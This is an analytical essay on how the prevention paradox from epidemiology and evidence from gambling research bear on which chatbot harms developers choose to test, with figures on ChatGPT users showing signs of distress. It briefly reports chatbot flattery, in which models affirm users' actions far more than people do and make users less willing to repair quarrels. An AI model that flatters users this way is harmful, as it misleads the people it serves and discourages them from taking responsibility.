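# Population averages and high-risk minorities in choosing which AI harms to evaluate

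## What is the prevention paradox, and what has it to do with testing AI?

The prevention paradox is the epidemiological finding that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a harm than a few people at high risk. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described it in the 1980s, mainly from work on heart disease, and other researchers have since looked for it in dementia, suicide, drinking and gambling. Developers of conversational models (language models that people chat with, such as ChatGPT or Claude) face a related choice between testing for severe harms that affect few users and testing for slight harms that affect many. Testing takes money and expert time, so a developer that tests thoroughly for one harm has less left for others.

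Suicide is the obvious example of a grave harm. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) gives an estimate that 1.2 million chatbot users a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent. They are a small share of all users, though a very large number of people, and only some of them will come to harm. Flattery is a milder problem with a wider reach, since anyone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may get a flattering reply. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, quotes a study in the journal *Science* in which chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average. The study also found that flattering replies made users less willing to take responsibility and mend a quarrel.

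Varma (2026), a public-health physician, says that public-health agencies must always prepare for rare catastrophes while they deal with everyday harms, and must now do both for AI, where a catastrophe could be as large as human extinction. That is sound advice for a government, but it doesn't tell a team with the budget for one more test which test to run. Rose's work at least shows which numbers the team would need.

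### Rose's argument

Rose set out the argument in a 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal*, *Strategy of prevention*, and more fully in a lecture that became *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). The lecture starts from a question that doctors ask: why did this patient get this disease at this time? Rose thought this was a good question, but it focuses on what separates the sick from the healthy within one population, and so misses any cause that everyone shares. If everybody smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing patients with healthy people would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only susceptibility would differ between them. Rose's real example was blood pressure. London civil servants had higher readings than Kenyan nomads, although readings varied about as much within each group. Fully explaining why one civil servant had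 higher blood pressure than another would not explain why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

Research on chatbots can have the same blind spot. Everyone who uses a given model is exposed to the same tendencies, so comparing harmed users with unharmed ones will mostly reveal differences between the users, such as illness or loneliness, except to the extent that some people use the model much more than others. To measure the model's own effect, researchers have to compare it with another model or an earlier version.

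Rose then gave figures on Down's syndrome by mother's age. The risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 34.6 per 1,000 for mothers over 45, about fifty times as high. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, and mothers of 40 and over had only 1%. In 100,000 births, mothers under 30 would therefore account for about 55 cases, half of the total, despite their minimal individual risk. Mothers of 40 and over, the group any doctor would have singled out, would account for about 14, or 13%.

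Rose used the name "prevention paradox" for a consequence of this arithmetic, which is that a measure can do a population a great deal of good while doing very little for each person who takes part. Later writers often use the name for the arithmetic itself, and *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* (2025) presents both ideas. Kelleher (2013) illustrates Rose's version in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*. Suppose that each of 300 million people has a 2-in-10-million chance of dying from some disease, and a public measure halves it. The measure saves thirty lives, yet it protects each person from a risk no larger than the one the average American accepts on an average car trip. This result is surprising but not contradictory, so, as Thompson (2016) observes in *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, it is not obviously a paradox in the philosophers' sense.

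The prevention paradox is also hard to keep in mind. John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, tells of a prominent epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose's insight, then complained that the police had fined a friend for driving "just over 80" on the motorway and asked why they didn't go after boy-racers instead. John thinks bad arithmetic is only part of the explanation. People have an ethical reason to help those in most danger and another to do the most good overall, and the two can conflict. Doctors are also trained to put the patient in front of them first, as Marmot remarks in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) describes an "individualising pull" that draws money, evaluation and political attention towards people at high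 risk. AI developers face this pull too, with a new headline about a chatbot and a person in crisis nearly every week, by MindSite News's reckoning. Those headlines may well be about the right harms, but they are poor evidence of where most of the harm lies.

### The high-risk strategy and the population strategy

Rose distinguished two ways of preventing disease. The high-risk strategy is to find the people most at risk and protect them, as when a doctor screens patients for high blood pressure and treats those who have it. The population strategy is to lower everyone's risk a little, for example by changing the national diet or getting people in general to wear seat belts.

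Rose saw merit in the high-risk strategy. The advice fits the person who gets it, so patient and doctor both take it seriously. In one trial, Rose's team screened about 20,000 London civil servants, picked out about 1,500 smokers with other signs of high risk, and counselled a random half of them. The results were excellent, and Rose thought this was because the men knew they had a special reason to stop. The strategy also directs scarce clinic time to where the need is greatest. And if a treatment has side effects, the people at highest risk have the most benefit to weigh against them.

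The drawbacks start with screening, which is costly and tends to attract the people who need it least. The strategy also leaves the underlying cause alone, so each generation needs it afresh, and it asks people to eat, smoke or drink differently from their friends. Above all, it rests on weak predictions. In a British heart-disease project that Rose cited, men with both the usual risk factors and signs of poor blood supply to the heart had a 22% chance of a heart attack within five years, against 4% for all men. That is a strong warning sign. Even so, nearly four in five of those men had no heart attack in that time, and because they made up only 2% of the sample, they accounted for just 12% of the attacks. (Some of Rose's critics reply that better prediction would mend this.)

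The population strategy targets the cause of disease, and its effect can be surprisingly large. Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. Once a healthier habit becomes normal, nobody has to keep persuading people one at a time. But each person gains little, so few are motivated to take part, and doctors get discouraged when only 5% or 10% of the smokers they advise quit. The small benefit to each person also disappears if the measure carries even a small risk. Rose's example was a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though its fatal complications affected only about one in 1,000 people a year.

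Rose did not think the two strategies usually compete. He expected many diseases to go on needing both, with the high-risk strategy protecting susceptible people for as long as the underlying causes were unknown or could not be controlled. But the first priority was always to find and control those causes. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (2022) also calls for a balance of the two wherever the paradox holds. Balancing them is harder within a testing budget than in public health generally, because an hour a clinician spends writing test conversations about suicide can't be spent on conversations about flattery.

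### The burden of harm, with a million users

To compare harms, a developer needs a common measure. The burden of harm is the number of people harmed multiplied by how badly each is harmed, summed over all groups:

burden of harm = sum over groups of (group size × risk × severity weight)

The severity weight measures how bad one case of a harm is compared with one case of another. The risk should be the extra risk the product adds. Tappin points out that whether a chatbot does harm depends on what would have happened without it, so a user who would have had the same bad week anyway does not belong in the sum.

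An imaginary chatbot has one million users, and every case of serious harm has a severity weight of 1 for now. One per cent of the users, 10,000 people, are high-risk users, whose heavy use, vulnerability or both give them a 20% chance of serious harm, well above average. There are 2,000 cases in this group. The other 990,000 users have a 1% chance each, which results in 9,900 cases, nearly five times as many. This is the prevention paradox, in which most cases occur among the many people at lower risk. If the larger group's risk were 0.1% instead, it would have 990 cases, fewer than the 2,000 among high-risk users, and the paradox would not occur.

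| Risk in the large group | Cases among 10,000 high-risk users | Cases among 990,000 other users | Share of cases from the large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 9,900 | 83% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,980 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 990 | 33% |

The two groups produce equal numbers of cases when the risk to ordinary users is about 0.2%, or one in 500. The large group produces more cases whenever the ratio of the groups' sizes is greater than the ratio of their risks. Here the large group is 99 times the size of the small one, so it produces more cases if the small group's risk is 20 times higher than its own, but fewer if that risk is 200 times higher. A developer who knows only that some users are in far more danger than others therefore knows very little about which group most of the cases come from. That depends on the risk to ordinary users, which is small and is the harder of the two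 risks to measure.

Severity can also reverse the result. In the first row of the table, if a case among the high-risk users is five times as bad as a case among the rest, the two burdens are almost equal, at 10,000 and 9,900. Any higher weight puts the high-risk users ahead. How to choose such a weight is itself disputed.

The example also shows why both of Rose's strategies appeal. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk for everyone it covers. It prevents one case for every 10 high-risk users it covers, and one for every 200 of the others, in the first row. Doctors call this figure the number needed to treat, and *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* uses it to explain why treating only high-risk people is efficient. But covering the larger group prevents 4,950 cases, while covering the high-risk group prevents 1,000. The number needed to treat matters more if the safeguard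 is expensive or annoying, and the total number of cases prevented matters more if it costs almost nothing per user, as a change to a model's training might.

### The risk curve

Real users do not come in two groups. They range from people who open a chatbot once a month to people who talk to it for most of the day. The risk curve is the relation between how much a person uses a product and that person's chance of harm. Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023), in *Gambling consumption and harm*, describe it as a graph with the amount of use along the bottom and the risk of harm up the side. A straight line means that even a little use adds some risk, which favours measures for the whole range of users. A line that climbs ever more steeply means that the heaviest users suffer most of the harm. (Researchers still argue over which of these shapes gambling has.)

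A second invented example shows how much heavy users' share of the harm depends on the shape of the curve relating use to risk. In this example, 990,000 people use a chatbot for one hour a week and 10,000 use it for twenty. If risk is proportional to hours of use, each heavy user faces 20 times the risk of a light user, and the heavy users suffer 17% of the harm, which matches their share of the hours. If risk instead grows with the square of the hours, each heavy user faces 400 times the risk, and the same 10,000 people suffer 80% of the harm.

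A straight curve makes harm exactly as concentrated as use, so any group of users suffers the same share of the harm as its share of the use. If a few people account for most of the use, they will suffer most of the harm even on a straight curve.

In *Associations between heavy episodic drinking and alcohol related injuries*, Rossow, Bogstrand and colleagues (2013) compared patients in an Oslo hospital who had alcohol-related injuries with drinkers from a national survey. They asked both groups how often they had drunk enough to feel clearly intoxicated. The risk of injury rose almost linearly with how often people got drunk. People who got drunk several times a month or more made up 6.6% of drinkers and 41.6% of the injured. Most of the injured were therefore outside this high-risk group, and Rossow and colleagues concluded that the prevention paradox held.

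The paradox held only narrowly, however, with high-risk drinkers accounting for 48% of injuries from violence. Whether most harm falls on "low-risk users" also depends on where the high-risk group begins. Rossow and colleagues chose a cut-off to capture the top 5% to 10% of drinkers. If they had also counted people who got drunk about once a month, the high-risk group would, by their own figures, have made up 12% of drinkers and had 55% of the injuries.

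Other risks climb faster. For tuberculosis, *Dose–Response Relationships between Levels of Alcohol Use and Risks of Mortality* (2021) reports a risk 1.57 times a non-drinker's at 25 grams of alcohol a day, 2.46 times at 50 grams and 6.03 times at 100, so each extra drink adds more risk than the one before. These estimates are very uncertain, and an earlier analysis found no significant effect below 40 grams a day and roughly a threefold risk above it. Cholesterol, however, had no such threshold when Rose and Shipley (1986) followed 17,718 middle-aged men for ten years. Deaths from heart disease rose with cholesterol across the whole range, even at the lowest levels.

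Some harms show the prevention paradox and others don't, so researchers have to check for it each time. Rose claimed only that it "seems to be common". Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found it in dementia. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed* (2024), they followed a population sample for 29 years and found that most people at high risk never developed the disease and that most cases came from people at normal risk. Phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder, is a clear exception. Screening newborns finds the few babies who have it, and a simple change of diet protects them, so nobody would propose changing the diet of all babies. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* (2020), which compares anti-smoking measures, concludes that the better strategy depends on the disease, on how its risk factors are spread, and on how far anyone can realistically reduce them.

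The most direct check is to work out how much harm arises at each level of use, by combining the number of people at that level with their risk. Sherk, Churchill and colleagues (2024), in *Distributions of alcohol use and alcohol-caused death and disability in Canada*, do this for drinking and call the result a "harm density function". A developer could draw the same kind of graph for a chatbot, with a separate one for each harm, since there is no reason to expect the graphs for flattery and suicide to look the same.

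### Targets, thresholds and safeguards

In AI development, an evaluation is a test of how a model behaves under set conditions. Its evaluation target is the harm and the group of users that the testers want to measure. For example, according to MindSite News, Slingshot, the company behind the chatbot Ash, stress-tested Ash and several general-purpose models with dangerous prompts, including questions about methods of suicide, to see whether the chatbot would recognise the risk and refuse a direct answer. The evaluation target here is dangerous information given to users who may be suicidal.

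A test's target should include both a harm and the group at risk, because the same reply can be harmless to one group and harmful to another. *The Problem of Atypicality* (2025) argues this for psychiatric patients, who may interpret an answer in unusual ways. Language models build their replies from statistical regularities across a whole population, so a reply that suits most people may be dangerous for these patients. A test that specifies the harm but not the group can miss that danger.

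A deployment threshold is a test result that stops, delays or restricts a model's release. For example, a developer might hold back any new model that gives information on suicide methods in more than one in 1,000 simulated crisis conversations. This rule limits how often the model fails in a crisis, but not how many people are harmed, because that also depends on how many users are in crisis and what they do with the answer.

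A safeguard is a protection that lowers the risk once people are using the model, and Rose's distinction separates targeted safeguards from universal ones. A targeted safeguard applies only to users or conversations that the developer's systems flag as high-risk, such as a crisis-line number that appears when someone writes about suicide. A universal safeguard is part of the product for every user, such as training that reduces flattery. Rose's warning about clofibrate applies especially to universal safeguards. Rose was more willing to presume a measure safe if it removed an unnatural exposure, such as smoking, than if it added something new, such as a drug. Training a model not to flatter seems closer to removing an exposure. A mental-health warning at the top of every conversation seems closer to adding something new, so by Rose's rule its advocates should have to show that it is safe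 before a million people see it.

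## In gambling, who suffers most of the harm?

Gambling researchers have found that a small minority of customers lose most of the money. Yet in most surveys, people with mild or no gambling problems report most of the harms. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things and group gamblers in different ways.

### A few customers lose most of the money

Gambling companies' records are the best evidence on spending, because gamblers remember their spending badly. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) cites a test in which 514 customers of an Australian betting site estimated how much they had won or lost there in the past thirty days. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure.

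Forrest and McHale obtained transactions from seven large online operators in Britain for the year ending in June 2019. Their sample of 139,152 accounts represents about 10 million. They ranked customers by total stakes, then calculated each group's share of the operators' revenue (stakes minus winnings). The top 1% provided 37.4%, the top 5% provided about 67% and the top 20% provided 89.2%. The bottom half provided 0.51%.

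Figures like these are top shares, the simplest measure of concentration. They are more complicated for gambling than for most businesses because some customers make money, as about 10% of these did that year. If Forrest and McHale had ranked people by losses, the biggest losers would have provided more than 100% of the revenue, because their losses also paid for other people's winnings. Ranking by stakes avoids this problem. It also keeps in the top group a heavy gambler who hit a jackpot that year but will probably lose the next.

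A top share also doesn't show how much money is involved. The top 20% included anyone who staked at least £1,389 over the year, so many of them were not heavy gamblers, and some lost only about £100. The top 1% staked more than £70,000 each, and a typical loss at that threshold was a few thousand pounds. Losses of that size would hurt many families, since the median British household had £29,400 a year to spend after tax.

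Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024) did a similar study in Norway, *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, using the records of Norsk Tipping, a state-owned monopoly. They drew a random 2% of its customers in 2019 and analysed the 39,475 who lost money over the year. Losses were concentrated in Norway too, but much less than in Britain.

| Group | Britain: share of revenue, customers ranked by stakes | Norway: share of losses, losing customers ranked by loss |
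|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% | 17.9% |
| Top 5% | 66.9% | 39.5% |
| Top 10% | 79.0% | 52.2% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. Forrest and McHale ranked people by stakes and included winners, while Rossow and colleagues ranked only the losers, by how much they lost. The British data cover individual accounts, and one person may hold several with different companies, whereas the Norwegian data cover everything a person played with the monopoly. The British operators sold betting, casino games and bingo, but 90% of the Norwegian losers had played Lotto, a weekly draw on which few people lose large sums.

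Norway also capped each customer's losses at 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month. The customer who lost the most in the sample lost 240,612 kroner over the year, almost exactly twelve times the monthly cap. Ranking people by their losses can only raise the top group's share of those losses, so it is unlikely to explain why Norway's figures are lower. The cap and the lotteries probably explain more of the difference.

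Losses were far more concentrated in some Norwegian games than in others. The top 10% of players accounted for 37.9% of losses on Joker, a lottery, and 86.9% on Bingoria, an online bingo game. In Britain, the top 1% of players provided 34% of revenue from bingo and 60% of revenue from virtual casino games. A single figure for "gambling" therefore averages over very different products.

### Equal concentration, unequal danger

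A top share describes one point in the ranking. To describe the whole ranking with one number, researchers often use the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to measure income inequality. They rank customers from the smallest spender to the largest and plot the share of all spending that the first 10% account for, then the first 20%, and so on, which produces the Lorenz curve. If everyone spends the same, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the spending, the further the curve falls below that diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the area under the diagonal, so it runs from 0 when everyone spends the same to 1 when one person does all the spending.

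Suppose nine customers spend £1 each and a tenth spends £11. The tenth customer makes up 10% of the customers and 55% of the spending. In a case this simple, the Gini coefficient is the difference between those two shares, 0.45. The coefficient stays the same if all ten customers spend a hundred times as much.

The Gini coefficient doesn't reflect how much customers spend overall, which is a serious weakness in a measure of danger. Forrest and McHale imagine two products with 1,000 customers each. Every customer spends £2 a week on the first and £200 a week on the second. Both products have a Gini coefficient of 0, though only the second is likely to ruin anyone. They raise the example because other researchers had proposed that regulators collect Gini coefficients from gambling companies and be stricter where the figure is higher. A regulator who did that would treat the £200 product as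 one of the safest on the market.

The Norwegian data contain a real case almost as stark. Belago, a slot-machine game played in bingo halls, and Extra, a lottery, had nearly the same Gini coefficient (0.64 and 0.63), but the average losing customer lost 8,153 kroner (about €690) on Belago and 601 kroner (about €50) on Extra. Keno, another lottery, had a far higher coefficient, 0.88, but an average loss of only 866 kroner. Belago has its own monthly loss limit, which caps the heaviest losses and so makes the game look more equal. Its players still lost more on average than those of any other game in the study.

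Similar Gini coefficients can also go with different top shares. Belago's top 1% accounted for 5.6% of its losses. Across all the monopoly's games, the coefficient was nearly the same, at 0.65, but the top 1% accounted for 17.9% of losses. This can happen because, as Rossow and colleagues note, the Gini coefficient responds more to differences in the middle of the ranking than at its ends, which are what matter for finding a small group of people in trouble.

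### From money lost to harm

Even a perfect measure of spending would not show who suffers the harm. If harm were proportional to losses, the bottom half of British customers would suffer about 0.5% of it and the top 1% would suffer 37%, so most of it would still fall outside the top 1%. But the same £2,000 loss can put one household in crisis and cost another only a holiday. Forrest and McHale expect that investigation would show many of the biggest customers to be rich people whose gambling is under control. They also cite Australian research on spending limits, which found that only 7% to 12% of gamblers who exceeded the limits experienced harm.

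People who gamble more often have a higher risk of harm. *Deriving lower-risk gambling limits from data collected in four cross-sectional Finnish surveys* (Kontto, Grönroos and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 14,163 Finns who had gambled in the past year. Compared with people who gambled on one day a month or less, those who gambled on five or six days had 1.6 to 5.2 times the risk of harm, depending on the type of harm and the year of the survey. Those who gambled on seven or eight days had 4.1 to 21.5 times the risk.

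Most people in the Finnish surveys gambled much less than that. The median gambler played on three days a month and spent 0.6% of their income. But a large group with a small risk can still produce most of the cases, as in the example of the million chatbot users. Researchers therefore have to count the harms in each group.

### Most reported harms come from outside the worst-affected group

Researchers usually sort gamblers by their answers to a questionnaire rather than by how much they spend. The most popular questionnaire is the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions on topics such as guilt, borrowing and betting more than one can afford. It divides gamblers into four groups: those with no problems, those at "low risk", those at "moderate risk" and "problem gamblers".

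Browne and Rockloff (2018), in *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox*, gave this questionnaire to 1,524 Australians who had recently gambled on something other than a lottery, and also asked them about 72 specific harms, from reduced savings to domestic violence. The researchers weighted the answers to match the known rate of gambling problems in the state of Victoria. For most harms, the three milder groups together accounted for more cases than the problem gamblers. This was true even of some grave harms, such as losing a job, separating from a partner or needing emergency welfare. The exceptions were some of the rare and severe harms.

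The names of the groups are misleading. Gamblers are classed as "low-risk" when they already report a few symptoms, whereas the low-risk group in Rose's work on heart disease was people unlikely to come to harm. Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, point out that the label means a smaller collection of problems. They also admit some circularity, since the questionnaire that sorts people by risk asks about some of the same harms that researchers then count.

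Two later surveys avoided most of this circularity by sorting people only on loss of control and signs of dependence, such as craving or returning to win back losses. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the first, a Finnish survey published in 2020, most financial, emotional and work-related harms occurred among people with less severe control problems. Most harms to health and relationships occurred among people with severe problems, as did most "social deviance", a category that includes crime.

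The second, *Gambling Harms and the Prevention Paradox in Massachusetts* (Volberg, Zorn and colleagues, 2021), analysed surveys from 2013 and 2014, before the state had any casinos. It scored people who gambled at least monthly from 0 to 7 on control and dependence, and counted how many of 20 harms each reported.

| Score for control problems and dependence | People | Average harms per person | Total harms | Share of all harms |
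|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,476 | 0.04 | 195 | 16.4% |
| 1–2 | 829 | 0.51 | 426 | 35.8% |
| 3–4 | 115 | 2.14 | 246 | 20.7% |
| 5 or more | 61 | 5.31 | 324 | 27.2% |

People outside the most severe group reported 72.9% of the harms, so Volberg and colleagues concluded that the prevention paradox held. They found that it held for every type of harm, unlike in the Finnish survey. Even for illegal acts, the most severe group accounted for only 37%.

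But the table shows that harm was spread unevenly among gamblers. Although people with no control problems outnumbered the most severe group by 73 to 1, the severe group reported about 120 times as many harms per person and so had the larger total. The paradox arises here because of the people in between, who had one or more signs of trouble. If Volberg and colleagues had started the severe group at a score of 3 instead of 5, it would have contained 3% of the sample and 48% of the harms. They chose 5 mainly to match the Finnish survey.

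Some features of the Massachusetts study probably affect the result, in directions that are hard to predict. Volberg and colleagues combined a random sample of residents with an online panel whose members reported harms three to four times as often, and did not weight the result to match the population. They also surveyed each person only once. Many people with one or two harms may have stopped after a bad experience, whereas serious gambling problems tend to come back. Volberg and colleagues accept that, over a lifetime, people with severe problems may suffer more harms in total than everyone else.

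### How low should the bar be?

These counts give a bankruptcy the same weight as a bout of guilt. Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, had already made this objection to earlier studies. They argued that researchers defined harm too broadly and confused gambling behaviour with its consequences. They also objected to yes-or-no questions, which don't record how often something happens. Someone who once paid a bill late gives the same answer as someone who pays late every month, though the second person is more likely to be a problem gambler.

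If the definition of harm is loose enough, the prevention paradox is bound to appear. Among 1,000 hypothetical gamblers, 20 of them problem gamblers, a strict definition might count 12 problem gamblers and 10 others as harmed, so problem gamblers make up 55% of the people harmed. A loose definition might count all 20 problem gamblers and 196 others, which reduces the problem gamblers' share to 9%. Once all the problem gamblers count as harmed, loosening the definition further can only add people from the larger group. If everyone counts as harmed, each group's share of the people harmed equals its share of the gamblers.

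Real surveys reach this ceiling. In Victoria, researchers used a screen with ten yes-or-no questions about harm. Browne and colleagues report that 100% of problem gamblers said yes to at least one, as did 59.4% of moderate-risk gamblers and 29.2% of low-risk gamblers.

The harms that lead to so many people being counted as harmed are mostly mild. In *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020) examined the ten harms from the list of 72 that low-risk gamblers reported most often. They judged six of the ten to be mere substitution, meaning that the person had spent time or money on gambling instead of on something else. For example, about a fifth of low-risk gamblers reported reduced savings and about a fifth reported spending less on other recreation, both of which would also be true of anyone who goes to a football match every week.

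Delfabbro and colleagues contrast these items with ones that more clearly describe damage. Among low-risk gamblers, 3.2% had lost sleep because they were up gambling, but only 1.3% had lost sleep from worrying about it. While 7.6% had spent less time with people they cared about, 3.8% had enjoyed that time less. Delfabbro and colleagues want to keep the milder items but give them less weight. For example, they suggest counting reduced savings only if the gambler rates it at least a moderate problem and blames gambling for it.

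This criticism weakens a finding in *National burden of gambling in Japan*, which attributes more than 60% of the people harmed to gamblers with no risk or low risk. The most common financial harms were reduced savings, reduced spending money and less spending on recreation, the same items that Delfabbro and colleagues consider doubtful. Counting people also gives someone with one small regret the same weight as someone who has lost their home.

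Some evidence supports including the mild items. Browne and colleagues cite a survey in Victoria in which gamblers who reported none of the ten harms were as content as people who didn't gamble, and no more distressed. Those who reported even one harm were worse off on average, and the gap grew with each further harm. In another analysis, each of five items that critics had dismissed predicted a lower quality of life on its own. So "reduced savings" may often be a sign that something is wrong, even if it is hardly a harm in itself. But unhappy people may also gamble more, and these comparisons can't separate that explanation from harm caused by gambling.

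### Measuring harm by lost quality of life

In a 2017 reply to Delfabbro and King, Browne and Rockloff argued that the debate should not be about where to set the bar for harm. They said harm is a matter of degree, like pain, and researchers should measure how much each person has without first deciding which harms are real. They also said their earlier work had made no claim about the prevention paradox. It had estimated how much quality of life each group of gamblers was losing and found that the low-risk group was losing the most in total.

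The method comes from the World Health Organization's work on comparing diseases. Health utility is a scale on which 1 is ideal health and 0 is a life not worth living. Researchers place a condition on the scale by describing the condition to people and asking how bad it would be. In the time trade-off version, people say how many years of life they would give up to live the rest in good health. They can answer "none", so a trivial harm can get a weight of zero.

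Browne and colleagues report that in Victoria a problem gambler loses 0.44 on this scale, a moderate-risk gambler 0.29 and a low-risk gambler 0.13. These are the kind of severity weights needed to calculate the burden of harm. A year as a low-risk gambler is equivalent to losing about 47 days of healthy life, and a year as a problem gambler is equivalent to losing about 160.

These severity weights shift little of the burden back towards problem gamblers, since they put a problem gambler's loss at only 3.4 times a low-risk gambler's. The low-risk group therefore carries the larger total burden whenever it is more than 3.4 times as big. Counts of harms show a much wider gap between individuals. In Tasmania, problem gamblers reported an average of 5.6 harms on the ten-question screen and low-risk gamblers 0.59, a ratio of more than nine to one.

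A lot therefore depends on the figure of 0.13, and there is some reason to doubt it. Only 29.2% of low-risk gamblers in Victoria reported any harm on the ten-question screen, and people who reported none seemed to be no worse off than non-gamblers. If 0.13 is an average over all low-risk gamblers, those who reported harm must have lost about 0.45 each, which is as much as a problem gambler loses. Either the ten questions miss much of the harm, or the weight is too high for many of the people researchers apply it to. Delfabbro and King suspected the second, because they thought the wording of the descriptions and the stigma attached to gambling might lead people to exaggerate mild harms.

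Another study used gamblers' satisfaction with their own lives, so no one had to judge a description. It measured how far each group's satisfaction fell below that of gamblers without problems, then added up the shortfalls. Problem gamblers accounted for 15.3% of the total, moderate-risk gamblers for 38.5% and low-risk gamblers for 46.2%. Browne and colleagues call these shares strikingly similar to those based on health utility in Victoria and New Zealand. In Tasmania, problem gamblers accounted for 17.8% of lost utility.

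Browne and Rockloff thought that only a very large bias would overturn their conclusion, and these shares support that view. Problem gamblers would account for half the total only if the losses of the other two groups were overstated more than fivefold.

An error of that size is possible because the comparison treats the whole shortfall in wellbeing as an effect of gambling. Some of it may come from heavy drinking, depression or poverty, which are common among people who gamble a lot. Browne and colleagues say nobody has yet properly separated out these conditions, and recommend comparing harmed gamblers with otherwise similar people. The estimates also left out the pleasure people get from gambling, as Browne and Rockloff conceded in 2017. A later study in Tasmania included benefits and found that gambling probably did people there more harm than good overall.

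### Severe harms and suicide

The case for concentrating on problem gamblers is strongest for severe harms. A survey in New South Wales asked about 21 moderate to severe harms, and Browne and colleagues report that about half of them fell on problem gamblers. In Massachusetts, the most severe group made up less than a third of the people with one, two or three harms, but at least 90% of those with nine or more. Raybould, Larkin and Tunney (2021), in *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, reviewed the research and likewise found that lower-risk groups had most of the harms, but that the worst ones, such as severe psychological distress, were most often found among problem gamblers.

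In a study of Indigenous Australians that Browne and colleagues also describe, gambling had led to separation or divorce for 0.3% of gamblers without problems and 21.5% of problem gamblers. The first group would have to be about 72 times the size of the second to produce as many separations and divorces. For household arguments, the rates were 0.9% and 44.7%, so the first group would have to be about 50 times the size of the second.

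Suicide is the gravest harm on any of these lists, and the surveys are nearly useless for studying it. Volberg and colleagues grouped suicidal thoughts and attempts with guilt, anxiety and depression, which are far more common, so their finding that emotional harm is widely spread mostly reflects those three. They also withheld any figure based on fewer than five people, as a survey of this size must often do for rare events. Surveys also exclude people who have died by suicide. To learn whether most gambling-related suicides occur among problem gamblers, researchers would need to link death records to gambling histories.

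The way a survey is carried out can also affect its results. In the Finnish data that Kontto and colleagues analysed, the share of gamblers reporting two or more harms rose from 3.3% in 2019 to 5.5% in 2023. But the 2019 survey was done by telephone, while most people in 2023 answered online or by post. Some of the increase may come from people admitting on a form what they wouldn't tell an interviewer.

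### What the dispute establishes

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Delfabbro and colleagues support measuring harm at every level of gambling, and Browne and Rockloff accept that a problem gambler is worse off than a low-risk one. They disagree mainly about how much a mild harm should count. Comparing the main results shows that the most severe group's share of the harm depends heavily on the answer.

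| Place | What researchers counted | Share from the most severe group |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 20 harms, all counted equally | 27% |
| Massachusetts | People with nine or more harms | 90% or more |
| Finland | Harms to health and relationships, and social deviance | More than half of each |
| New South Wales | 21 moderate to severe harms | About half |
| Tasmania | Lost health utility | 18% |

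Some of this variation comes from differences in place and in how the most severe group is defined. But the two Massachusetts rows come from the same people answering the same questions, and the share is about a quarter in one and nearly all in the other. Anyone who says that most gambling harm falls on problem gamblers, or that most of it doesn't, has to specify which harm they mean, how bad it must be to count, and how they add it up.

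## How are harms from chatbots spread across their users?

Gambling researchers have added up the harm in each group of customers, but nobody has published a similar count for chatbots. Developers have estimated how often signs of trouble appear in conversations, and other researchers have followed heavy users and collected accounts from people who say a chatbot harmed them. The results suggest that a small group of users accounts for a disproportionate share of intensely emotional use and that mild problems are far more common than severe ones, but they don't establish which group suffers most of the harm.

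### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The best-known figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They estimate prevalence, which is the share of users, conversations or messages in which something occurs. They come from production traffic, meaning real conversations with a released model rather than tests. The numbers of people in the table were calculated assuming 800 million weekly users, the figure in the news report *chatgpt sees one million users in mental distress*.

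| Sign | Share of users in a week | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show more than one of these signs, so the total is at least 1.2 million people and at most about 3 million. ChatGPT has grown since then. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) puts its weekly users at 900 million. At the same percentages, that would mean 630,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI warned that its percentages might change substantially as its methods improved, and for events this rare even a good classifier flags many people who are in no danger.

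All three signs look rarer when OpenAI counts messages instead of users. About one user in 1,400 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but only one message in 10,000 does. A user counts after a single worrying conversation, whereas the total number of messages includes everything else that person typed, such as requests for recipes. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows the signs. If they send five times as many, it is one in 35. (The two suicide figures are harder to compare, because the count of messages also includes implicit signs.)

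A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people are counted every week. If they are, 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning over a year, but if the group changed completely each week, the yearly figure would be 7.8%. This matters for prevention because a developer can find and protect a small, stable group much more easily than a large one whose members keep changing.

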